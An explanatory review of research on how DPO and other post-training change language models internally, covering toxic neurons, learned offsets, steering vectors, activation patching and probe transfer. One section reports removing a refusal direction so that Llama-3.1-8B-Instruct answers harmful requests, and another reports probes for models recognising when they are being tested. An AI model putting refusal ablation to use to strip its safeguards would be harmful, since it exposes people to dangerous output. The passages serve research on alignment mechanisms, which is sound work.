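DPO barely changed the model's weights, including the toxic vectors. All had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Yet the toxic neurons became less active. Since their key vectors were almost the same, their input, the residual stream, must have changed. Lee and colleagues compared the residual streams of the original and DPO-tuned models just before the MLP in layer 19 and found a consistent shift away from the region that activates the toxic neuron in that layer. They call this shift a learned offset.

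Much of the offset seems to come from neurons in earlier layers that are inactive on these prompts. Most of their value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of that change in the neuron's output. For example, if a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by −0.001 along the offset, its output moves by +0.0001 along the offset. The 19 layers before layer 19 contain 77,824 neurons, and changes of this size in all of them would add up to almost 8.

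Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the weight changes small. But the penalty applies to output probabilities, not to weights, so the low learning rate and short training run (about 6,700 pairs) may matter at least as much.

The offset did not appear in the same form in a second model, Llama-2-7B. DPO lowered its toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, again with almost no change to the toxic vectors, but Lee and colleagues found no matching shift in the earlier value vectors. In Llama 2, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and both fell for the most toxic neurons. In both models, the suppressed behaviour can return, so DPO did not remove the capacity for it.

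### Why the toxic neurons are not enough

The toxic neurons became less active after DPO, but this doesn't show how much of the reduction in toxicity came from that change. The 2024 workshop paper *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reports that ablating the most toxic neurons did not reproduce DPO's effect, and attributes only 31.8% of the reduction to deactivating them.

A revised version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), puts the share at 4.9%, measured by how much less the toxic neurons wrote along the probe's direction. Ablating all 128 toxic neurons had a larger effect on the generated text, lowering GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.409, about 18% of the drop that DPO produced. The share depends on the measure, but all of these estimates are below a third.

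The final version, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), extends the test to four models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the original study, also co-wrote this one. The researchers trained each model with DPO on the same toxic and non-toxic pairs. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and measured toxicity again. They used a different toxicity classifier from the earlier studies.

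| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The original explanation worked best for GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues developed it on, and explained almost nothing in Llama and Gemma.

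A few neurons can still have a large influence on toxicity. Li and colleagues found 36 toxic neurons, out of 196,608, in the multilingual model mGPT. Lowering their activations cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. But Li and colleagues chose how far to lower the activations, so their result doesn't show how much of DPO's effect passes through such neurons. Yang and colleagues measured that by patching in the activations that DPO had produced.

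### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each MLP neuron writes along the toxic direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along that direction afterwards, and the others wrote more. DPO's net effect on the MLPs is the small difference between these opposing changes.

They sorted the neurons that wrote less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity still writes toxicity when its activation is negative. For example, if the vector's component along the toxic direction is −0.5 and the activation is −0.1, the neuron writes +0.05 in that direction. Raising the activation to −0.06 cuts this to +0.03.

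The table shows each group's share of the neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO. The shares are based on the number of neurons, not on how much they reduced toxicity.

| Model | Toxic vector, positive activation | Toxic vector, negative activation | Anti-toxic vector, positive activation | Anti-toxic vector, negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 6.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 50.9% |
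| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.4% | 24.4% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7% | 20.3% | 20.2% | 29.8% |

Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in the other two models. In GPT-2, patching only two of the groups, the toxic vectors with positive activations and the anti-toxic vectors with negative ones, reproduced 98% of the effect. In Llama, the same two groups reproduced only 12%, although they contain about half of the neurons in the table.

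The patching results are good evidence that the effect is spread over many neurons, but weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms. About half of the neurons in the three larger models have negative activations, so small random changes would also produce four groups of roughly equal size. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the change in a neuron's activation and how closely its value vector aligns with the probe, and they describe the changes as largely random. The groups also include only neurons that changed in the helpful direction. Patching only those neurons should lower toxicity because it leaves out the harmful changes, which is probably why it sometimes outperformed DPO. Patching every MLP neuron would be a fairer test of how much of DPO's effect comes from the MLPs.

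The toxic and anti-toxic labels also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, roughly for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, neither label fully fit most neurons, because 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one direction and away from another.

Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to the probe, without using any activations from the DPO models. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, although the continuations overlapped somewhat less with real Wikipedia text. The result shows that many slight changes can have a large combined effect, but it doesn't show that DPO makes the same changes.

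### What the dispute settles

The two groups disagree about how many neurons account for the drop in toxicity. The later evidence is stronger, because Yang and colleagues measured how the text changed when only the toxic neurons changed, while Lee and colleagues observed that those neurons became less active. The learned offset may still be part of the explanation, since a shift in the residual stream would also alter many other neurons' activations. Whether one such shift could account for everything DPO does is a separate question.

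The studies agree that DPO hardly changes the model's weights and leaves it capable of writing toxic text. They also agree that DPO changes activations throughout the MLPs, and that copying those activation changes into the original model lowers its toxicity. DPO therefore changes the model's internal processing as well as its output.

Both accounts rely on activations averaged over 20 tokens of generated text, which is a weakness because a model writes different text after DPO. Toxic neurons would probably be less active on polite text even if no weights had changed. Lee and colleagues' comparison of residual streams is less affected by this problem because it uses the same prompts. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a patching method that avoids it. At every step, both models process the same text so far, and the researchers copy the chosen neurons' current activations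 from the DPO model into the SFT or base model.

### Attention heads and context reliance

Neither study compared attention patterns. Lee and colleagues report that the attention heads' weights before and after DPO had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and Yang and colleagues patched only MLP neurons. The similarity figure can't rule out a change in attention. A vector can move by about 14% of its length and still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its original value, and the offset shows that tiny weight changes can add up. The offset also changes the input to later heads, so attention probably changed at least slightly.

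The patching results suggest that new attention weights aren't necessary for most of the effect, since the patched models kept their original heads. But the heads' attention patterns may still have changed in response to the patched neurons. One could test whether those changes matter by running the DPO model with the original model's attention patterns on the same text and checking whether toxicity stays low.

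Attention heads do contribute to toxic text. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that masking 36 selected heads in Llama-3-8B reduced toxicity by 16.4% with little effect on fluency. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), reversing the sign of the outputs of 8 to 32 heads in Mistral also made its text less toxic, but reversing random heads did not. Neither experiment involved DPO, but both show that DPO could in principle reduce toxicity by changing attention heads.

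The toxicity result does generalise across languages. Li and colleagues trained mGPT with DPO on English pairs alone, and its chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over 17 languages. The same 36 neurons became less active across those languages, and toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. Training therefore changed something more general than the model's response to particular English words.

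The result is harder to extend to context reliance because the two kinds of training reward different things. In the toxicity data, the non-toxic continuation is better whatever the prompt says, so a fixed offset suits the task well. By the log-odds criterion, a reward gap that is the same for every prompt doesn't reward the model for using the context differently. In Context-DPO, the right answer is "Komšić" for one passage and another name for the next, so a fixed offset can't produce it.

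A fixed offset could still make a model follow passages more often, either by weakening its recall of "Charles III" or by shifting later heads' attention towards the passage. Either change would leave the weights almost unchanged, so telling them apart would require measuring attention patterns and neuron activations on the same questions before and after training.

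## Whether DPO amounts to adding one direction to the activations

Lee and colleagues found a fixed offset that formed part of their explanation for one behaviour. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO in general works by adding one fixed vector to a model's hidden states (the contents of its residual stream), and that it therefore teaches models "how to act, not what to believe". Their claim is the strongest form of the view that preference fine-tuning changes only outputs, because a network can add the same vector after every prompt without reading any prompt differently.

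### Why a preference looks like a direction

The argument starts from the last step of the computation. The score a model gives to token $y$ after prompt $x$ is the dot product $h(x) \cdot e_y$, where $h(x)$ is the final hidden state and $e_y$ is a vector that belongs to the token. The softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, so the total cancels when one compares two tokens:

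$$\log \pi(A \mid x) - \log \pi(B \mid x) = h(x) \cdot v, \qquad v = e_A - e_B.$$

The log-odds of A over B therefore depend only on how far the hidden state extends along $v$. If A is the preferred token and $c$ is the reference model's log-odds, the gradient of the DPO loss $L$ with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h L = -\beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(h \cdot v - c)\big)\, v.$$

The factor in front of $v$ is a single number, so the loss always pushes the hidden state along $v$. The prompt affects how strong the push is.

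For example, suppose "Komšić" has the vector $(1, 0)$, "Charles" has $(0, 1)$, and the hidden state is $(2, 3)$. The log-odds of "Komšić" over "Charles" are $2 - 3 = -1$, so "Charles" is more likely. Adding $v = (1, -1)$ to the hidden state gives $(3, 2)$, and the log-odds become $+1$.

### Nearly parallel shifts in Llama-2-7B

To test the idea, Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH. They recorded the final-layer hidden state on new prompts before and after training, and averaged the shifts to get a single vector, $v^\star$. For most prompts, the shift had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$. The researchers also collected the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure the size of the shifts along perpendicular directions. The second-largest value was typically less than a tenth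 of the largest, so they call the change "effectively rank-one".

They then edited the hidden states directly. Pushing the original model's states along the preference direction improved its alignment scores and made its text less toxic, but pushing too far made responses drift from the prompt. Subtracting $v^\star$ from the tuned model's states reversed DPO's effect on its behavior, almost completely at full strength.

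The subtraction result adds less evidence than it seems to. If a tuned state is the original state plus something close to $v^\star$, subtracting $v^\star$ roughly restores the original state, and at the final layer almost no computation remains except converting that state into token scores. The experiment does show that the rest of the shift made little difference to average helpfulness and toxicity scores.

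The addition result is harder to interpret because Raina and colleagues define the direction in two ways. They sometimes use the mean shift, which can be computed only after training a model, and sometimes $e_A - e_B$, the difference between the vectors of a preferred and a rejected token, which requires no training. Adding $e_A - e_B$ directly raises the preferred token's score, and it would do so even if DPO worked in an entirely different way.

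Two of their other observations follow from the algebra. They computed the DPO gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state and found that the gradients were all parallel, which the gradient formula guarantees for any fixed pair of tokens. They also found that $h(x) \cdot v$ rose after training. For a single token, this is equivalent to DPO making the preferred token more likely relative to the rejected one.

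### From one token to a trained model

The derivation covers a choice between two tokens at the same position, but DPO compares whole responses. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) accepts the identity but points out that it holds exactly only at the position where the two responses first diverge. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the hidden states differ and the softmax totals no longer cancel. If two 100-token responses differ from the first token, the identity holds exactly at only one of the 100 positions.

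Jafari and colleagues also note that $v$ changes with the pair of tokens. For one training example it might be "Komšić" minus "Charles", and for another "Kering" minus the name of Arsenal's real owner. The identity does not imply that these directions are similar. The claim that they reduce to a single direction depends on a further approximation, that the model is linear around its starting point.

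Training also changes weights, not hidden states, and the same weights serve every prompt. A simplified case shows what follows. Suppose the final hidden state is $W a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation vector that reaches the last weight matrix, $W$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then shifts the hidden state for prompt $x$ by

$$\Delta h(x) = \eta \sum_i g_i\, \big(a_i \cdot a(x)\big)\, v_i,$$

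where $a_i$ is the activation vector of training prompt $i$, $v_i$ is the direction for its pair of tokens, and $g_i$ is the positive number in front of $v$ in the gradient formula. Each prompt's shift is a mixture of all the training directions, weighted by how closely its activations resemble those of each training prompt.

Suppose two training prompts have activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and $g_i$ and $\eta$ are 1. Each vector's dot product with itself is 101, and their dot product with each other is 99. The first prompt therefore moves by $101 v_1 + 99 v_2$ and the second by $99 v_1 + 101 v_2$. If both pairs reward the same thing, such as a polite opening, then $v_1 = v_2$ and both prompts move by $200 v_1$. If instead the prompts contain different passages, and the first supports "Komšić" while the second supports "Charles", then $v_2 = -v_1$. The large terms nearly cancel, and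 the prompts move in opposite directions, by $2 v_1$ and $-2 v_1$.

The parallel shifts may reflect the training data as much as the DPO objective. General preference datasets reward many of the same qualities across prompts, which favours a common shift. Data like Bi and colleagues' Context-DPO pairs, where the preferred name depends on the passage, should produce more varied shifts. Raina and colleagues didn't test such data.

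Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) appear to prove the broader claim in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The paper states that one step of gradient descent on a preference loss is equivalent to steering with a strength equal to the learning rate. However, the proof moves the hidden states directly along the average gradient over the dataset instead of updating the weights, and it yields a single vector for all prompts because of this averaging. The loss also omits the reference model.

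Even if the equivalence held exactly for one step, it wouldn't extend to a full training run, because each step changes the network that the next step's gradient depends on. Wolf and colleagues similarly distinguish fine-tuning, which takes many small steps that affect several behaviours, from steering, which takes one large step in a single direction.

### Parallel shifts can still depend on the prompt

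A change along one direction can still differ in size from prompt to prompt. Raina and colleagues write the change as $\Delta h(x) \approx \alpha(x)\, v^\star$, where the number $\alpha(x)$ varies with the prompt. If $\alpha$ is 0 for a harmless request and 5 for a dangerous one, the model has to distinguish the two requests to produce the right shift. Raina and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues in which safety training had roughly this effect, shifting the activations for unsafe requests while leaving those for ordinary ones almost unchanged.

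The shifts aren't quite parallel either. Each has a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the mean shift, so its component perpendicular to the mean is 28% to 39% as long as the whole shift. At 0.94, these components account for about 12% of the total squared length. The second singular value is less than a tenth of the first, so no other direction can account for more than a hundredth as much squared length as the first. The 12% must therefore be spread over more than a dozen directions, as one would expect if it depended on the content of each prompt.

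A small component of the shift in activations can determine the model's answer. Suppose a shift has a common part of length 9.4 and a prompt-specific part of length 3.4. If the common part raises the scores of "Komšić" and "Charles" equally, only the prompt-specific part affects which name scores higher. One could measure how much these components matter by removing them from the tuned model and testing it on questions whose answers depend on a passage.

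Several features of the experiment also make a common shift more likely. Raina and colleagues recorded one state per prompt, presumably the one that predicts the first token of the response, and Lin and colleagues found that chat models differ most from base models near the start of an answer. Raina and colleagues also applied DPO to a base model that had not been through SFT, so some of the common shift may be a move towards writing like an assistant, which SFT would normally have produced already. They also set $\beta$ to 1, ten times the 0.1 used in many DPO runs. At that setting, a small change in log-probability is enough to make the loss small, and small changes are more likely to look linear.

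Measuring at the final layer also doesn't show how the shift arose, since changes in attention, in what heads write or in MLP neurons could all produce it. Raina and colleagues examined other layers too and found that a single direction dominated mainly from about layer 22 of 32 upwards. This is compatible with more varied changes in earlier layers that produce a similar shift in later ones.

### Evidence that the change is localised

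*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) supports the low-rank view with activation patching. Chaudhury replaced the hidden states of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with those of its Instruct version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in 80 response pairs. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, around layer 8 of 16. Patching the base model's states into the Instruct model changed little, and replacing states with random noise had almost no effect.

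In a further test at layer 9, Chaudhury kept only the four strongest components of the tuned model's activations. They account for about 15% of the variance, yet patching them in had as large an effect as patching in the full activations (161.6 against 160.3 in log-probability).

These results are weaker evidence about DPO than they appear. Chaudhury's charts label the tuned model "DPO", but they compare a base model with an instruct model, so the differences could come from other training stages. The four components also approximate the tuned model's activations, not the difference between the two models. Activations can have a few dominant components even if the change from training does not.

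The patching also doesn't show that the change began in layer 8 rather than an earlier layer. The small effect of the last layers is odd. If the patch covered every position, replacing the final layer's states should have made the base model score responses almost exactly as the tuned model does. A larger effect in the middle layers would then mean that the patched model favoured the preferred responses more than the tuned model does.

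One possible explanation is that the patches carried information about the response. States recorded while the tuned model processed a preferred response raised the measure, and those recorded on a rejected response lowered it. The patches may therefore have shifted the base model's predictions toward the recorded response, in addition to transferring the effect of tuning.

A separate regression related the distance between the two models' activations at each layer to the gain from patching. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at that layer went with a smaller gain.

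### Steering as a substitute for DPO

If DPO mostly adds a vector to the activations, adding one by hand should work about as well. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*, tried this without any training. They ran five finished chat models on 100 preferred and 100 rejected answers, subtracted the average activation for rejected answers from the average for preferred ones, and added the result to one layer while the model generated text. One vector came from answers to mathematics problems and another from answers to coding problems. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval before and after adding the matching vector.

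| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

The steered models also outscored models trained with DPO on the same 100 pairs, by a relative 2.6% to 20.5% on GSM8K and 2.6% to 23.1% on HumanEval. But these margins imply that DPO barely changed some of the models. Mistral's GSM8K score works out at about 0.44 after DPO, against 0.45 before, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama's HumanEval score stayed at about 0.78. DPO normally uses far more than 100 pairs, so the comparison shows that steering can improve scores more than DPO when there is very little data, but not that it matches a full DPO run.

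The gains may also be slightly inflated, because La Cava and Tagarelli reported the best configuration for each model and tested on small subsets of the benchmarks. The results depended heavily on the strength of the vector. Every model showed signs of too much steering at a coefficient of 1.0, and for Mistral and the smallest Llama these signs began between 0.4 and 0.6.

Still, a constant vector can't contain the answer to any particular problem. If it makes a model better at mathematics, it must change how the model works through the numbers in the prompt, perhaps by making it write out more steps. A change that is the same for every prompt would then improve how the model uses context.

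Adding a fixed vector to the activations may harm a model's other abilities more than fine-tuning does. Wolf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the desired behaviour at first increases in proportion to the vector's size, while accuracy on unrelated questions falls with its square. Their experiments on Llama 2 13B fit this pattern. They expect fine-tuning to do less of this damage because it can adjust several behaviours together.

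A single direction also captures some preferences much better than others. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small add-on matrices in the attention layers, on pairs whose preferred response expressed a specified concept. For 150 concepts, they compared the average change in hidden states with a standard steering vector for the same concept. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching the language or output format. They agreed less for concepts such as argument framing, where the right change depends on the preceding text. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that low agreement with one steering vector doesn't rule out a match with some other fixed direction.

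Steering towards personal writing preferences also works much better for some traits than for others. It can weaken when a vector taken from style examples is applied to summaries or emails, and it becomes less effective as more vectors are added together.

A fairer test of Raina and colleagues' claim would be to train a single vector and a full set of weights on the same preference pairs. *YaPO* (2026) describes two methods for learning steering vectors from preference data, BiPO and RePS, and BiPO's objective closely resembles DPO's. If full DPO produced a behaviour that the best single vector couldn't, that would be evidence that DPO does more than add one direction to the activations.

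### Full-rank updates to the weights

The weight changes seem inconsistent with the low-rank picture. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that DPO, PPO and related methods changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights in most of the models examined, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in every layer, and the main exception was the normalisation layers. The updates were also almost full-rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and DPO's updates to the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had, on average, 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

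A full-rank weight update can produce activation shifts that are close to low-rank, because the shifts depend on both the update and the activations it multiplies. Suppose training adds $0.01$ to each diagonal entry of a two-by-two weight matrix. This update has full rank and acts equally in every direction. Given the activations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, it produces the shifts $(0.1, 0.01)$ and $(0.1, -0.01)$. Each shift has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with their average, and the second singular value of the matrix of shifts is a tenth of the first. The shifts are nearly rank-one only because the two activation vectors point in nearly the same direction.

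This example also suggests another explanation for Raina and colleagues' measurements. If the final hidden states for different prompts already point in similar directions, any training that slightly lengthens those states will produce parallel shifts. Comparing $v^\star$ with the average hidden state of the original model would show how much of the result this explains.

However, full rank is weak evidence of a complex change, because rank counts every direction in which the weights change, no matter how small the change is. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have full rank with only 4,096 non-zero entries, or 0.02% of the total, so a scattered set of tiny changes will usually have nearly full rank. The singular values of the weight updates would be more informative, because they would show whether a few directions account for most of the change.

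A low-rank update also does not imply a constant shift in the activations. Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank add-on matrices that alter the queries and keys of attention heads. The resulting change in attention between two tokens depends on the activations at both, so the same matrices can have different effects in different contexts.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a constant steering vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, a fixed vector that some networks add after multiplying by the weights. Llama 2 has no biases in its attention layers or MLPs, so DPO can only approximate a constant shift there, by changing the matrices that multiply the activations.

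### What a constant shift would do to context reliance

If DPO added the same vector $u$ after every prompt, the effect on how much the model relies on context would depend on where in the network it added $u$.

Adding $u$ to the final hidden state, after the last normalisation step, changes the log-odds of A over B by the same amount, $u \cdot (e_A - e_B)$, for every prompt. By the log-odds criterion, a passage still has exactly the same effect as before, so such a shift couldn't make a model follow passages in general.

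Added in an earlier layer, the same vector can change what later heads read. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of token positions, adding $u$ to the residual stream at every position changes the match between a query $q_i$ and a key $k_j$ to

$$(q_i + W_Q u) \cdot (k_j + W_K u) = q_i \cdot k_j + (W_Q u) \cdot k_j + \text{terms that are the same for every } j,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The terms that are the same for every token cancel in the softmax, but $(W_Q u) \cdot k_j$ doesn't. If it equals 1 for "Komšić" and 0 for every other token, and the head previously gave the name 0.10 of its attention, it now gives the name 0.23. If $u$ matches something that the keys of passage names have in common, the head will attend more to whichever name the passage contains. The frozen-model controller that Zhang and colleagues built shows that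 fixed vectors can increase context reliance in practice.

Evidence for a single direction doesn't settle whether a model attends to its context differently. Raina and colleagues scored helpfulness, safety and similarity to reference answers, but didn't alter the context in any of their tests. One could add each layer's mean shift to the untuned model, one layer at a time, then change the name in the passage and record the log-odds of both names. Repeating the test with the attention weights held at their original values would show how much of any increase in the passage's effect came from a change in where the heads attend.

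## Probes and feature dictionaries compared across models

A probe, such as the toxicity classifier for GPT-2, tests whether a model's activations encode a particular property. Applying the same probe to two checkpoints tests whether training changed how the model encodes that property. Feature dictionaries allow a broader comparison because they split activations into thousands of recurring directions without anyone choosing the properties in advance.

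### What a transferred probe shows

To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on true and false statements, record the residual stream $h$ at one position, and fit a vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is high for true statements and low for false ones. They can apply $w$ unchanged to another model. If $w$ works there, both models encode truth along a similar direction. If $w$ fails but a probe refitted on the second model succeeds, the second model still encodes the information, but in a different form.

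Two models can encode a property in the same way but use it differently. Suppose a probe's output $w \cdot h$ is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones in both models. If the later layers of one model add this number to the score of "True" and those of the other subtract it, the probe works equally well on both models, but the number has opposite effects on their answers.

Laubrock found that probes distinguished human from AI texts much better than the models' answers did. On textbook summaries, the probes had a median sensitivity of 3.70, close to the measurable maximum of 3.73, while the models' answers to the same plain prompt scored between −0.49 and +1.64. In a separate experiment, he added 1,994 labelled authorship judgments on news texts to otherwise identical SFT data. The answers shifted in the direction the labels implied, but the probes at the text positions changed little.

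However, a probe can pick up information that is already present in the text. Classifiers that counted words did at least as well as Laubrock's probes, so the probes' success doesn't show that the model had inferred who wrote the text.

A probe can be right where the model is wrong even if no information was lost on the way to the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0. It gives answer 1 a score of −2 when 0 is correct and −1 when 1 is correct. The model therefore always answers 0, but its score for answer 1 always shows which answer is correct.

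### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with SFT and Instruct models on four subjects, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. Its Llama SFT model comes from the Tülu 3 project and is not an earlier stage of Meta's Instruct model. The difference between those two models therefore doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning, though comparing the SFT model with the base model does show what one SFT run did.

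For knowledge, the models judged whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The researchers copied the hidden state at one layer and token from the true statement to the false one and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this at every layer and token to map the influential positions, which were the city, the country and the last token. Across seven datasets, the Llama base model's map had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the Instruct model's map and about the same correlation with the SFT model's.

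These correlations make the maps look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and many cells match because they are zero in both maps. Individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also scaled each map separately, which hides any overall change in strength.

States copied from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but states copied in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and develops new ones. The new ones need not contain new facts, since the base model could also fail to use the same fact represented in a different form.

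The truthfulness probes use the difference between the average hidden state for true statements and the average for false ones. Each probe was built from five datasets and tested on a sixth, rotating through all six. On the Llama Instruct model's hidden states, the base model's probe averaged 93.2% accuracy and the Instruct model's own probe averaged 92.7%. On the SFT model's hidden states, the base model's probe averaged 91.3% and the SFT model's own probe averaged 90.6%.

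Du and colleagues also added or subtracted the truth direction to flip the models' answers. The base model's direction worked about as well in the post-trained Llama models as their own directions did. This is stronger evidence than probe transfer because it shows that the later layers still respond similarly to the direction.

Refusal was different. The researchers found a refusal direction by comparing hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. They removed it to reduce refusals of harmful requests and added it to produce refusals of harmless ones. The table shows the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with directions from different models.

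| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect, while the SFT model's worked fairly well even though its post-training was separate from Meta's. SFT alone can therefore produce a direction that works in the Instruct model. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its direction may reflect harmful subject matter more than refusal. The three directions also came from different token positions, which could make them less similar. In the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base model's direction cut the chat model's refusal rate from 85% to 13%, so refusal directions sometimes transfer from base models.

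To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which change how certain a model is but barely affect the order of its predictions. They picked the ten clearest examples in the last MLP layer of each model. Base and post-trained models shared eight to ten of them, with nearly identical weights, so the researchers conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But this comparison covers only weights, and the neurons could still be more or less active after training, as happened to the toxic neurons after DPO.

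### Probes on successive checkpoints

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Olmo's published checkpoints to detect whether a prompt is a test of the model. The probe directions from the SFT, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. The base model's direction was less similar to the later ones, at 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the change in direction therefore came before DPO.

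A cosine doesn't measure how strongly the states vary along a direction, so DPO could still have amplified the signal. The signal also stayed only weakly related to what the models wrote. In the 7-billion-parameter model, its correlation with mentions of being tested was at most 0.05 in the base version and 0.15 in the final one.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for truth made fewer errors on Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints than on its base model, at every number of labelled examples tested. So post-training can make a property easier to decode.

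### DPO separates preferred and dispreferred examples

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, observed that hidden states became more separable after DPO itself. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model to adopt personas such as "agreeableness". Each prompt quoted a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The preferred answer was "Yes" for statements that fit the persona and "No" for the rest. After full fine-tuning, the final hidden states for the two kinds of statement were generally further apart and more tightly clustered.

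Some of this separation follows from the task, because a model that learns to answer correctly will usually move the two groups apart along the direction that sets the log-odds of "Yes" over "No". Since the preferred answer depends on the statement, the log-odds criterion also predicts that the statement will gain influence. The increased separation fits this prediction but doesn't show whether earlier layers process the statement differently.

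Im and Li also explain why DPO learns distinctions faster when the model already represents them clearly. For persona $i$, let $b_i$ be the average hidden state for statements that fit the persona minus the average for statements that don't. If only the output matrix is trainable, the first update follows the mean of these vectors, $\bar b$, and improves persona $i$ in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. For example, if $b_1 = (4, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the mean is $(2, 0.5)$ and the products are 8 and 0.5, so the first update helps the first persona 16 times as much as the second. In full fine-tuning, the loss also fell faster for personas whose statements were already easier to separate.

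### Crosscoders and their artefacts

Probes find only the properties researchers look for. Feature dictionaries allow a more open-ended form of model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed. A sparse autoencoder, the standard kind of dictionary, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. People interpret each direction, or feature, by reading the texts that activate it most.

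A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. For each text $x$, it computes a single strength $f_j(x)$ for feature $j$ and uses it to reconstruct both models' activations:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}.$$

The vectors $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are the feature's decoder vectors, and the $c$ terms are constants. If a feature's decoder vector is large for the chat model and zero for the base model, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model. Researchers compare the two sizes with the score

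$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right),$$

which is 0 for a base-only feature, 0.5 for one of equal size in both models and 1 for a chat-only feature. Most features turn out to be shared. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found most scores on a similar scale near 0.5, whether it compared a base model with an SFT model or with one trained by reinforcement learning.

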